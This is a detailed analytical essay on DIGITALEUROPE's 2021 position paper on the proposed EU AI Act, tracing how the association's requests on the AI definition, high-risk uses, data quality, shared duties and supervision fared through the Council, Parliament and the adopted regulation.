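# DIGITALEUROPE's 2021 position paper on the proposed EU AI Act

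## The paper, its author and the law it answered

*DIGITALEUROPE's initial findings on the proposed AI Act* is a ten-page position paper dated 6 August 2021. In it, DIGITALEUROPE (2021), the Brussels trade association of the digital technology industry, gave its first reaction to the proposed AI Act. The European Commission had proposed this regulation on artificial intelligence on 21 April of that year. The association supported a law aimed at high-risk uses of AI, but thought the Commission had made its scope too broad and compliance too expensive.

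DIGITALEUROPE posted the same text on its website on 10 August. The paper itself is dated 6 August, the day the Commission's public feedback round on the proposal closed, which is probably no coincidence. The round drew 304 submissions, according to a note on the legal site JD Supra. DIGITALEUROPE may well have submitted its paper, but the matching dates don't prove that it did, and the paper doesn't mention the round.

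The association called the paper an initial assessment and promised an in-depth analysis with concrete recommendations later. No such separate analysis seems to have appeared. The August paper's fourteen footnotes mostly cite articles of the proposal and other laws. It contains no cost figures or studies, and many of its requests are for clearer wording.

### Who DIGITALEUROPE is

In 2021 DIGITALEUROPE had nearly ninety corporate members, along with national trade associations from 28 countries. Its corporate members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Huawei, Microsoft, SAP and Siemens, as well as companies not usually considered tech firms, such as Bayer, Roche, HSBC and Mastercard. The health companies probably help explain why medical devices are the only product sector the paper discusses at any length.

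The association was involved in the Commission's work on AI well before the proposal. In 2018 the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members. Schyns (2023), in *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found that nearly half of them represented businesses and that the first draft of the AI Act drew heavily on the group's advice. DIGITALEUROPE had a seat, and its Director-General, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, was co-rapporteur for the group's assessment list, a checklist for trustworthy AI, as DIGITALEUROPE (2019) announced when the group presented its ethics guidelines. A year later DIGITALEUROPE (2020) responded to the Commission's White Paper, the policy document that preceded the proposal. The Commission had therefore heard the association's views before it drafted the law, and some of what DIGITALEUROPE praised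 in August 2021 may have come from its own advice.

*The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021) puts DIGITALEUROPE's lobbying budget at €1.25 million a year, with 15 lobbyists. The budget figure is the lower end of the range DIGITALEUROPE declared in the EU Transparency Register. It was the highest of any digital trade association; the next two, DOT Europe and BSA, declared €500,000 each. Several members spent far more on their own lobbying, including Google (€5.75 million) and Microsoft (€5.25 million). The organisations supply these figures themselves, and the EU does little to check them.

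More recently, The Brussels Times' *Big tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report* placed the association among the ten biggest spenders in a digital sector that now spends €151 million a year on lobbying. DIGITALEUROPE dislikes being called a Big Tech lobby. In a February 2026 reply to Corporate Europe Observatory, it pointed to its 120 corporate members and 43 national associations, and noted that it publishes its recommendations. Its membership is broad, but it included the largest American platforms when the association wrote the August 2021 paper.

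### What the Commission had proposed

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) traces the AI Act back to 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen, as incoming Commission president, pledged legislation on AI in her political guidelines.

The proposed Act counted software as AI if its developers had used one of the techniques listed in Annex I and it produced outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It sorted uses of AI by risk. It would ban a few, including social scoring by public authorities and certain kinds of manipulation. People would have to be told when they were dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake. Most other systems would face no new obligations.

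Most of the law concerned the group in between, the high-risk systems, which Schyns put at 10 to 15 per cent of all AI. Annex II listed existing EU product laws, such as those on machinery, toys and medical devices. AI that was a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, was high-risk if that law already required an outside check. A system could also be high-risk because it was used in an area listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, critical infrastructure, policing or migration.

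Hiring is on the Annex III list, so a company that sells software for ranking job applicants would, as the "provider", have to run a risk-management system, meet standards for its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, give customers instructions, make human oversight possible, and reach a suitable level of accuracy and cybersecurity. Before selling the software, it would have to carry out a conformity assessment to show that the software meets these requirements. The company could do this itself, but some other systems, including medical devices, would have to be assessed by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised. The company would then put the CE mark on its product, enter it in an EU database and keep monitoring its performance. The employer who bought the software, called the "user" in the 2021 proposal, would have much lighter duties.

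This approach came from the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general system of product safety law. Under that framework, legislators write broad requirements and standards bodies turn them into detailed harmonised standards. A manufacturer that follows those standards is presumed to comply with the law. National market surveillance authorities would enforce the AI Act, and a new European AI Board would coordinate them.

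### The seven key messages

DIGITALEUROPE opened with a summary of its findings in seven points:

- The law's objectives, and its focus on high-risk cases, were appropriate.
- Its scope needed refining, so that companies could tell whether they fell under it.
- Some requirements would be hard to carry out, above all if harmonised standards were not ready.
- Legislators should look again at how the law split duties between providers and users.
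- Product safety rules would be a difficult fit for most companies, and for small software firms in particular.
- National authorities might apply the law in different ways, so it needed safeguards and coordination.
- Compliance would bring high costs and much paperwork, with small companies and start-ups hit hardest.

Only the opening point is praise, but the body of the paper contains more support for the proposal. The association welcomed a detailed list of high-risk uses, saying it would create legal certainty, and asked for more concrete entries. It accepted a ban on practices "proven to be particularly harmful". It strongly supported harmonised standards and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes for developing and testing AI, but complained that the sandbox plan was too timid. It did not ask the EU to drop the law or replace it with voluntary codes. It disagreed with the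 Commission about how much software the law should cover, who should bear the duties, and what proof of compliance should cost.

### From proposal to law

Under the EU's ordinary procedure, the Commission proposes a law, and the Council (the member states' governments) and the European Parliament each agree on their own version. Negotiators from all three then work out a single text in meetings called trilogues.

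The August paper reached the Council and Parliament early in their work on the proposal. According to a Council of the EU working document (2021), governments had until 26 October 2021 to send written comments on Articles 1 to 29 and the first four annexes. The Council's first compromise text followed in November. Parliament named its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, in December, and its members had tabled thousands of amendments by the June 2022 deadline. The governments unanimously adopted the Council position on 6 December 2022. Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. Trilogue negotiations produced a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act became law in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

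DIGITALEUROPE later commented on the whole law twice more. Its *Joint Statement* (2022), issued with its national associations on 5 December, made four recommendations to member states. Ministers voted the next day, so it could hardly have changed the Council's text. The tone had shifted a little. The association still supported the focus on high-risk uses, but it now led with competitiveness. It said that only 3 per cent of the world's AI unicorns (private start-ups worth over a billion dollars) came from the EU, and that private investment in AI was ten times higher in the United States.

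In the other paper, of 16 October 2023, DIGITALEUROPE (2023) compared the Council and Parliament positions in the middle of the trilogues and again asked for flexibility in who carries which duty. It wanted negotiators to reject Parliament's plan for a fundamental rights impact assessment by the companies and authorities that use high-risk systems, which it called "merely duplicative". In the summary it posted two days later, it also asked for a 48-month transition period. These papers show what the association considered unfinished after the Council and then Parliament had taken their positions, but they are an imperfect guide to the fate of the 2021 requests because new subjects had come up in the meantime. General-purpose AI, meaning systems such as large language models that have no single intended use, takes up a good part of the later debate but does not appear in the August 2021 paper.

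### Matching texts and the problem of influence

A request from August 2021 can count as having survived if the legal text later moved, fully or partly, the way DIGITALEUROPE had asked. Anyone can check this by comparing the texts. The test is generous, since almost any redrafting will look like a success when the request is as vague as "clearly defined" prohibitions. Specific requests are better evidence because it is clear whether they were met, as with the request to make sandboxes compulsory for member states.

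Even a perfect match between DIGITALEUROPE's requests and the final law would be weak evidence of its influence, because many others were asking for the same things. The clearest case is the definition of AI, which the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2021) called "unnecessarily broad" on 29 July, a week before DIGITALEUROPE did. European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a joint statement by AI associations from seven countries, contains the same complaint and has the same date as DIGITALEUROPE's paper. In a press release on 14 September, DOT Europe (2021) made most of DIGITALEUROPE's requests, asking for a narrower definition, a tighter high-risk category, more practical rules on training data and clearer duties along the supply chain. In *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)*, the employers'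 federation BusinessEurope welcomed the risk-based approach but found the definition too broad and wanted the high-risk rules refined. Bitkom, the German digital association, made similar requests that autumn.

These groups were not independent either, since Bitkom is a member of DIGITALEUROPE and DOT Europe has large technology companies on its board. In September 2022 the United States also sent the Czech presidency of the Council an informal paper in which, Schyns reports, it criticised an "over-inclusive" definition and unclear criteria for high-risk uses. The Council then narrowed the definition, but the text alone does not show whose argument worked or whether officials had reached the same view themselves.

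Academic research doesn't close this gap. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultation. All kinds of organisations supported some regulation, but businesses worried less about the harms of AI and preferred laxer rules, and the difference was larger in countries with strong commercial AI sectors. That places DIGITALEUROPE's views in the business mainstream, but the study doesn't cover whether organisations got what they wanted. Two student theses come closer to the question of influence. Loehr (2022), in *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*, used computer-assisted text analysis to study interest groups' influence through the public consultation, a method that can detect convergence between texts more easily than its cause. Kappert (2023), in *Who has access?*, used Transparency Register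 data to examine which groups got access to the Parliament and the Commission, though groups with access did not necessarily have influence.

Schyns assembled the most detailed record of lobbying contacts from freedom-of-information requests, interviews and Parliament's meeting data. By mid-January 2023, members of the European Parliament had reported 1,012 meetings on AI with 551 lobbyists. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56 per cent of the meetings, and Google had the most, with 28. DIGITALEUROPE is not in the top ten, where the lowest entries have nine meetings each, so MEPs reported no more than nine with it. Schyns quotes the association on the Act only once, on who should bear responsibility for general-purpose AI, and none of the documents she describes links it to a particular change in the text. Corporate Europe Observatory found that corporate interests accounted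 for 66 per cent of MEPs' meetings on the Act in 2023 and 86 per cent of those held by senior Commission officials, but these figures cover business as a whole.

In February 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the "lobby blitz generated the desired results". The group inferred this mostly from the fact that the text moved the companies' way after they lobbied. The inference is plausible for the definition of AI, but it held up badly for general-purpose AI. Schyns thought strict obligations highly unlikely there, yet the final Act imposes duties on the providers of such models, with heavier ones for the most powerful.

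The records also have gaps where they matter most. In Parliament, only the lead negotiators on a law had to report their meetings. Reporting was voluntary for other members, and their assistants, who do much of the drafting, were not required to report. Council diplomats did not have to declare lobby meetings. DIGITALEUROPE had member associations in most EU capitals, and any conversations they had with their own governments before December 2022 would have left little public record.

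## Which software counts as AI and which uses count as high-risk

Under the 2021 proposal, a company first had to work out whether its software was AI, and then whether the product or its use made it high-risk. DIGITALEUROPE thought both the definition of AI and the list of high-risk uses were too broad.

### The definition in the proposal

Article 3(1) made the definition depend on a list of techniques as well as on a system's outputs. The list, Annex I, had three groups:

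- machine learning, including deep learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which reason from facts and rules that people have written down;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (revising a probability as data come in), and search and optimisation methods.

DIGITALEUROPE objected to including logic-based, statistical, search and optimisation methods in the proposed Act's definition of AI, but not to including machine learning. It called the former rather "basic" algorithms. It argued that firms would have to assess software not conventionally called AI, even where that software raised no major concern about data, opaqueness, safety or reliability.

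A program that finds the shortest round trip for a delivery van with fifty stops learns nothing, but it counted as AI under the proposal because it uses a search method and produces a recommendation. The objection is right about that. The practical effect would have been small, though, because planning a van's route is not a high-risk use, so the program would have faced none of the Act's main requirements. Its maker would still have had to check this, which would take some work, but the claim that the definition "dramatically increases the scope of the legislation" is mostly true of the Act's formal scope.

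The definition matters more, and DIGITALEUROPE had a better case, when the same method serves a use listed in Annex III, such as allocating tasks to workers. If a route planner also decides which driver gets which round, it becomes high-risk. Its maker must then meet the full set of requirements, even though the software is a search routine whose every step an engineer can read.

A good reply, however, is that the law should regulate the use, whatever the technique. Suppose a public authority uses a form checker that rejects benefit claims under fixed rules. One badly written rule can turn away thousands of eligible people, and it makes no difference to them whether a programmer wrote the rule or a model learned it. DIGITALEUROPE partly agreed, and the same 2021 paper praised the proposal for looking at the actual purpose of a system's use. *AI Act trilogues* (2023), DIGITALEUROPE's comparison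 of the Council and Parliament positions, went further and asked for "technology-neutral" risk categories.

This fits poorly with DIGITALEUROPE's 2021 suggestion to define AI by only those techniques that may pose a high risk "due to their evolving nature or other aspects of their functioning". Read literally, "evolving" covers systems that keep learning after release but not those that a developer trains once and then freezes, even though a frozen hiring model can also discriminate against applicants. The phrase "other aspects of their functioning" would cover such a model, but it gives legislators no criterion for deciding what else to include.

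The remedy also puts the test of risk inside the definition, so a company would have to know whether its technique was dangerous before it knew whether its software counted as AI. The proposed Act used the same definition for its bans and for the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, neither of which depends on a system being high-risk. A definition built around high-risk techniques could have left some systems outside both the bans and the duty.

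### What governments wrote in autumn 2021

The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a working paper of 18 November 2021, collects written comments on the proposal from 17 member states. The public version has some passages blanked out, but it shows that at least ten of the governments thought the proposal's definition of AI was too broad or likely to prove so.

Several member states objected more strongly to the Act's definition of AI than DIGITALEUROPE had. Portugal called Article 3(1) and Annex I together "absurdly vague" and circular, because a list of AI techniques that includes practically all computational techniques specifies nothing. Austria thought the definition would classify almost any modern software code as AI. Slovakia asked for one practical example of a true AI system that used only the statistical and search methods in Annex I, and doubted that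 any existed. Belgium pointed out that randomised controlled trials are a statistical approach. Estonia wanted the definition to cover only the more complicated uses of machine learning and deep learning.

Denmark's submission, which also circulated separately as the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) of 3 November, identified autonomy as missing from the definition of AI. Denmark asked for a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law) stating that software that merely automates codified rules is not AI. It also doubted that the Commission should be able to change such a basic term by amending an annex. Czechia wanted the whole definition in the body of the law.

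The reasons the governments gave in these comments suggest that DIGITALEUROPE's paper did not influence them, though it could have, since the comments were due on 26 October, eleven weeks after the paper. Sweden was concerned about its police, who use simple information systems with fixed algorithms. Belgium mentioned its immigration office, and Finland mentioned the rule-based methods already in use across its public sector. These are concerns of public authorities that use software, and DIGITALEUROPE had raised none of them. It had not complained about the Commission's power to amend Annex I either.

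One government, the Netherlands, came close to DIGITALEUROPE's proposed remedy. It wanted the Act to cover only systems whose "specific characteristics" justified additional rules but, like DIGITALEUROPE, did not say what those characteristics were.

### From Annex I to the adopted definition

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which ministers adopted as the Council position, removed Annex I and its separate category for statistics, search and optimisation. To count as AI, a system now had to work with "elements of autonomy" and infer how to reach its objectives, using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

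They still appeared in the recitals, but now counted as part of a system that learns or reasons. A recital on machine learning lists logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation among its methods, and the recital on logic-based approaches also lists search and optimisation. Another recital excluded systems that only execute rules written by people. That would exclude the form checker, but the route planner's status was still open to argument. The Council therefore met DIGITALEUROPE's complaint in part, because logic-based approaches, to which the association had also objected, stayed in the definition itself.

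Parliament dropped the list of techniques. It defined an AI system as a machine-based system with "varying levels of autonomy" that generates outputs for explicit or implicit objectives. This was close to the OECD's definition, which Portugal had offered as a model in 2021. Parliament's wording was easier to align with other countries' rules, but it was hardly narrower than the Commission's, since a low level of autonomy was enough and the system did not have to infer anything.

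In October 2023 DIGITALEUROPE asked negotiators to combine Parliament's and the Council's definitions of AI. It found Parliament's wording closer to international practice, but thought the Council's better separated AI from merely advanced software because it referred explicitly to autonomy and system-generated outputs. Parliament's text also mentioned autonomy. By then DIGITALEUROPE had stopped asking for a definition based on evolving techniques.

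The adopted Act does combine them. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system, designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect a physical or virtual environment. The system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", a system that never changes after its release can still be AI, so the Act did not adopt the 2021 remedy. Nearly the same wording appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating document of 24 November that sets the successive versions side by side. The OECD had revised its own definition along these lines earlier that month.

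The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 on the definition partly address the original complaint. They treat the ability to infer as the key condition and place several kinds of software outside the Act: systems that improve or speed up established methods of mathematical optimisation, basic data processing such as ordinary spreadsheets and descriptive statistics, classical heuristics, and simple predictions such as forecasting from a historical average. These exclusions very probably cover the delivery route planner.

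The guidelines mention linear and logistic regression in the passage on optimisation, but it is unclear how far the exclusion applies to credit scoring. Banks have long used logistic regression to score borrowers, and assessing people's creditworthiness is on the high-risk list. If the exclusion covers this scoring, a lender could escape the Act by using an older technique for the same decision, which supporters of regulating the use wanted to prevent.

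### The list of high-risk uses

DIGITALEUROPE wanted the entries in Annex III to be concrete enough to exclude "ancillary or trivial" uses that pose no safety risk. It gave one example in a footnote, warning that the entry on the "management and operation of critical infrastructure", as written, could cover AI-supported office management software.

The proposal already contained the limit DIGITALEUROPE wanted. Although Annex III, point 2 was headed "Management and operation of critical infrastructure", it covered only systems intended as safety components in running road traffic and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 3(14) defined a safety component as one that has a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Software that books meeting rooms at a power company does not fit either description. Software that schedules emergency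 repair crews might, because its failure could leave a gas leak unattended, but that use is not trivial.

The entry on allocating tasks to workers would have been a better example. The adopted Act treats task allocation as high-risk only when it is based on individual behaviour or personal traits, so planning software that gives each driver the nearest round now falls outside that entry.

The Council removed three uses from the list: deepfake detection by police, crime analytics, and checking the authenticity of travel documents. It added critical digital infrastructure and life and health insurance. The deletions helped police and border authorities, in line with concerns Sweden had raised. The additions fell largely on business, so for DIGITALEUROPE's members the Council's list was, if anything, longer than the Commission's.

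Parliament added systems meant to influence elections, and the recommender systems of very large social media platforms. DIGITALEUROPE objected that both additions duplicated duties in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The final list includes the election systems and both of the Council's additions, but not the recommender systems.

#### Changing the list

For later additions to Annex III, the association also asked for robust, evidence-based assessments, early involvement of stakeholders, and a suitably long transition period.

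The proposal already partly met the request for evidence. Under Article 7, the Commission could add a use only within the eight existing areas, and only if its risk was at least as great as that of uses already listed. The Commission had to consider, among other things, whether reports or documented allegations showed that such systems had caused harm. Article 7 did not require the Commission to consult industry or give companies extra time.

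Parliament came closest to granting the request for consultation. Its version required the Commission to consult industry, independent experts, civil society and affected groups where relevant, to hold public consultations, and to publish the results. The Netherlands had asked for something similar in 2021. The November 2023 draft dropped the clause, and the adopted Article 7 includes neither a duty to consult nor a transition period.

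The Council allowed the Commission to remove uses from the high-risk list as well as add them, a change that could help companies but that DIGITALEUROPE had not requested. A use could be removed only if it no longer posed a significant risk and its removal didn't lower the overall level of protection. Parliament wanted a power of removal too, and the final Act has one. Parliament would also have let the Commission create whole new areas and consider risks to the environment, democracy and the rule of law. DIGITALEUROPE opposed those wider grounds in 2023, and the final Act's test for adding uses does not include them.

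### Exempting uses that pose little risk

A more precise list cannot remove every trivial case, because the same use can be decisive in one product and incidental in another. For example, one program may rank job applicants while another only converts their CVs to a common format. The Commission's proposal had no exception for the second program if it fell within a listed use. The Council and Parliament each added one, on different terms.

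| Version | When a listed use is not high-risk | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Never | No exemption to claim |
| Council, 2022 | Its output is "purely accessory" to the decision and so unlikely to create a significant risk | Apply criteria that the Commission would set within a year |
| Parliament, 2023 | It poses no significant risk of harm | Notify an authority, which has three months to object |
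| DIGITALEUROPE, 2023 | It poses no significant risk, or does not materially influence decisions | Document the assessment and show it on request |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | It poses no significant risk, meets one of four conditions and does no profiling | Document the assessment, register the system and show the assessment on request |

The Council would have exempted a listed system if its output was only accessory to a decision. Parliament would have exempted one that posed no significant risk of harm, judged by the risk's severity, intensity, probability and duration, and by whom it could affect. Suppose a school used software to assign pupils to exam rooms without anyone checking, and this counted as a listed use. The Council's exemption would not apply, because the software makes the whole decision, but Parliament's probably would, because little harm could result.

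DIGITALEUROPE preferred Parliament's criterion but wanted to add a condition on human involvement. A system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk and also either made decisions autonomously or directly informed them, "materially influencing decisions and diminishing an individual's decision-making autonomy". The association presented this as a merger of the two approaches, but it is narrower than Parliament's test alone because a system would have to meet both conditions. The provider of a dangerous system could argue that an official always makes the final choice, although that argument is weak where officials usually follow the system's recommendation.

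DIGITALEUROPE objected more strongly to the notification procedure. Using the Commission's working assumption that 10 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk, it warned that authorities might receive hundreds of notifications a month and that companies might face delays of up to twelve months. The concern about staffing was reasonable. The numbers are less convincing, because the 10 per cent is an estimate of how many systems would be high-risk, not of how many providers would claim an exemption, and the association showed no calculation for the monthly figure.

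Under Parliament's text, a company could start selling before the three months were up, but it risked a fine if it had classified the system wrongly. A cautious firm would probably have waited, which is why DIGITALEUROPE called the procedure an unintended pre-market approval.

The final Article 6(3) starts from the presumption that a listed use is high-risk. It exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet at least one of these conditions:

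- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment covered by the list.

A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them, is always high-risk. The program that converts CVs can therefore qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks applicants on their personal data cannot. DIGITALEUROPE's version did not include this rule.

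DIGITALEUROPE got nearly everything it wanted on procedure. The provider assesses its own system, documents the reasons and hands them over if an authority asks. Registration in the EU database is the main addition. The phrase about materially influencing decisions also resembles DIGITALEUROPE's wording of 16 October 2023, and the timing suggests that the association may have influenced the text. According to the Council of the European Union's negotiating document, talks on classification had ended inconclusively on 2 and 3 October, and by 24 November the draft contained both the phrase and the documentation duty. But the negotiators were already working on a compromise between two tests, and combining them was an obvious way to reach one. The resemblance is a reason to look for meeting records or earlier drafts, but it doesn't prove that DIGITALEUROPE influenced the wording.

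The Commission can change the four conditions later, though it needs "concrete and reliable evidence" to widen the exemption. The Act also required it to publish guidelines on Article 6 by 2 February 2026, with a comprehensive list of examples of uses that are and are not high-risk. Such a list would be close to the concreteness DIGITALEUROPE asked for in 2021, but the Commission missed the deadline.

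### Prohibited practices

DIGITALEUROPE's 2021 paper asked legislators to define the bans clearly so that they would not accidentally cover acceptable practices, but it did not say which bans were unclear. The Commission's proposal prohibited harmful subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition and similar biometric identification by police in public places. The Council extended the ban on social scoring to private companies. Parliament removed the police exceptions, limited the identification of people in recorded footage, and added bans on biometric categorisation, predictive policing, emotion recognition in several settings, and the untargeted scraping of facial images. By 2023 DIGITALEUROPE wanted a clear line between social scoring and credit scoring, and it thought the ban on emotion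 recognition was too broad because such systems can detect fatigue in pilots and drivers. The adopted Act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, with an exception for medical and safety reasons that would cover detecting fatigue in pilots. It also prohibits scraping facial images to build recognition databases, and narrower forms of predictive policing and biometric categorisation. The Act contains more bans than the Commission proposed, but several are narrower than Parliament wanted.

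## Data quality, shared duties, supervision and sandboxes

A company with a high-risk system has to know what the law requires of it, what it can leave to its customers, and who will check that it complies. DIGITALEUROPE thought the proposed Act required providers to do some things that only users could do and others that nobody could. The group's main example was the rule on data.

### Data "free of errors and complete"

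Article 10(3) of the proposal required training, validation and testing data to be relevant, representative, "free of errors and complete". DIGITALEUROPE considered this "almost impossible to achieve in practice", and on the literal wording it was right. A set of 200,000 old job applications will contain wrong dates and missing exam results, and no provider can prove that it has found them all. The maximum fine for breaking Article 10 was €30 million or 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, the same as for using a banned practice.

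The Commission probably never meant to demand perfect data. A recital in its proposal described datasets that were error-free and complete "in view of the intended purpose of the system". But recitals only help to interpret a law, and Article 10(3) had no such qualification. The Council and Parliament each added one. A Council negotiating document of 25 September 2023 shows both versions alongside the provisionally agreed text.

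| Version | How representative | Errors and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | "representative" | "free of errors and complete" |
| Council, 2022 | "representative" | "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" |
| Parliament, 2023 | "sufficiently representative" | "appropriately vetted for errors" and "as complete as possible in view of the intended purpose" |
| Trilogue agreement, 2023 | "sufficiently representative" | the Council's wording, followed by "in view of the intended purpose" |

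The adopted Act uses the agreed wording, so companies no longer face a zero-error rule. Parliament's word "vetted" would have suited them even better, because an inspector can tell from a company's records whether it vetted its data. It is harder to judge whether the data is as free of errors as possible, because someone has to decide how much more cleaning the company could have done.

DIGITALEUROPE objected in part that the relevance and representativeness of data change with the use, and that the user is often better placed to assess them. The reference to the intended purpose largely answers this objection. A provider that sells software for ranking applicants to German warehouses must take account of the place and setting in which it intends customers to use the software, but it does not need data on French nurses. The proposal already made users responsible for the relevance of any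 input data they control, and the negotiators added that this data must also be sufficiently representative.

DIGITALEUROPE also objected that there was no common understanding of terms such as completeness and no recognised method for achieving it. The new wording addresses neither problem. "Sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible" make the rule achievable but don't specify how much checking is enough, so companies will have to look to technical standards.

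Finally, the association argued that developers sometimes need erroneous or incomplete data to make a system robust. This is true of some flaws but not others, and DIGITALEUROPE did not distinguish between them. A speech recogniser trained only on studio recordings will do badly in a noisy call centre, and under the agreed text its developer can argue that background noise in the training data is not an error for that purpose. But if past recruiters wrongly labelled qualified women as unsuitable, a system trained on those labels will learn to repeat the mistake. Parliament's version expressly covered labels, but the agreed text does not mention them.

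DIGITALEUROPE added that "similar problems" affected the rules on transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but gave no examples. The Council later limited providers' risk management to risks they can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information, and the negotiators kept that limit. This change fits DIGITALEUROPE's general request to tailor the requirements to what companies can do.

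### Who carries the duties

DIGITALEUROPE objected to placing most duties on the provider, because a provider cannot foresee every use of its system or what data customers will later feed into it or use to retrain it. For example, an employer might buy software for ranking applicants and retrain it on its own past hires, who were mostly men. The employer's data would then affect the ranking, even if the provider had chosen the original data carefully.

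The example supports DIGITALEUROPE's point about control, but the Commission's proposal required providers' risk management to cover only the intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Under Article 28, a user who changed the purpose of a high-risk system or substantially modified it became its provider and took over the duties. The vendor therefore stayed responsible for the system the employer had retrained unless the retraining counted as a "substantial modification", a term that DIGITALEUROPE asked legislators to clarify in a footnote to its paper.

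The Council replaced Article 28 with a new Article 23a. Under that article, a company became the provider if it put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modified one, gave an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, or marketed a general-purpose system for high-risk use. Parliament kept Article 28, with similar conditions, and added duties between companies in the supply chain. The original provider had to give the new one its technical documentation and reasonable help, and component suppliers had to agree in writing what information and access they would provide.

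artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* gives the adopted rule, which combines the two approaches. A distributor, importer, deployer (the Act's new name for a user) or other third party can become the provider. The original provider must then cooperate, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. Component suppliers need a written agreement with the provider, though the Act exempts most free and open-source components.

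Deployers also gained duties. A Council of the European Union document of 24 November 2023 shows that negotiators had agreed to make them assign human oversight to competent people, keep logs for at least six months, and tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. The adopted Act includes all three duties. The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) recognise that deployers can cause harmful bias too, and let them process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct it.

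#### Dividing duties by contract

DIGITALEUROPE proposed letting the parties divide responsibilities by contract. This is attractive because they usually know better than legislators who controls the data and who can fix a fault.

The Council granted a small part of this. Under its text, a company that put its name on someone else's high-risk system became the provider "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocated the obligations differently. A retailer could therefore sell a system under its own brand while the manufacturer kept the provider's duties. In its December 2022 statement, DIGITALEUROPE again asked for a broader freedom to allocate responsibilities by contract "when relevant". During the trilogues, negotiators had the rebranding clause in square brackets, marking it as unsettled. The Council presidency's compromise of November 2023 left it out, but it is in the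 adopted Article 25.

Such a general freedom would have had a serious drawback, because the stronger party usually writes the contract. A large software company could require a recruitment agency with twenty staff to accept responsibility for training data that the agency has never seen and cannot correct. Job applicants, who have no part in the contract, would then depend on the agency's ability to comply. Companies can already share the cost of a fine or a lawsuit by contract, but shifting the legal duty itself also changes whom the authorities can hold to account.

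To address this problem, Parliament proposed Article 28a, which would have made unfair contract terms non-binding if a company imposed them on a small firm or start-up that supplied parts or services for a high-risk system. Unfair terms included those that shifted fines or related legal costs onto the other party. The Council wanted the article deleted, and the adopted Act does not contain it. The Act does allow the Commission's AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms, which small firms can cite in negotiations.

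#### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Parliament also added a major new duty for deployers. Before using almost any system on the high-risk list, they would have had to assess its likely effect on people's fundamental rights and plan how to reduce the harm. Without such a plan, they could not have used the system. All except small firms would also have had to notify the authorities and try to involve representatives of the people affected, giving bodies such as equality and consumer agencies six weeks to respond.

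This fitted DIGITALEUROPE's 2021 argument better than its later position did. It had written that risks to fundamental rights depend on the particular use and that the provider will often be unable to assess them. The deployer is the obvious alternative. Yet in 2023 the association opposed the assessment as duplicative. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already requires impact assessments for risky uses of personal data, so there was some overlap, but that is a reason to combine the two assessments, as the negotiators did.

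The Council position had no such duty. Its presidency told governments in November 2023 that some form of the duty was "absolutely necessary" for a deal with Parliament, and proposed a lighter version without the six-week consultation. The adopted Act limits the duty mainly to public bodies and private companies that provide public services. The duty also covers deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Most private employers that use hiring software are exempt, so the assessment won't be required in many cases where only the deployer knows how the system affects people.

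### Supervision by national authorities

DIGITALEUROPE wanted the European AI Board and the Commission to have enough power to ensure, in close cooperation with industry, that national authorities applied the Act consistently. It also asked for safeguards against disproportionate national decisions, tight limits on access to source code, and penalties in line with the GDPR. Governance, source code and fines were still unresolved two weeks before the final trilogue.

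| Request | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI Board | More independent of the Commission, with a wider advisory role | An independent EU AI Office instead | An advisory Board, and an AI Office inside the Commission |
| Check on national decisions | Review by the Commission, as proposed | Review by the Commission, as proposed | Review by the Commission, with a shorter deadline |
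| Source code as a last resort | Yes | Access to models instead, as a last resort | Yes |
| Highest fine | €30 million or 6% of turnover | €40 million or 7% | €35 million or 7% |

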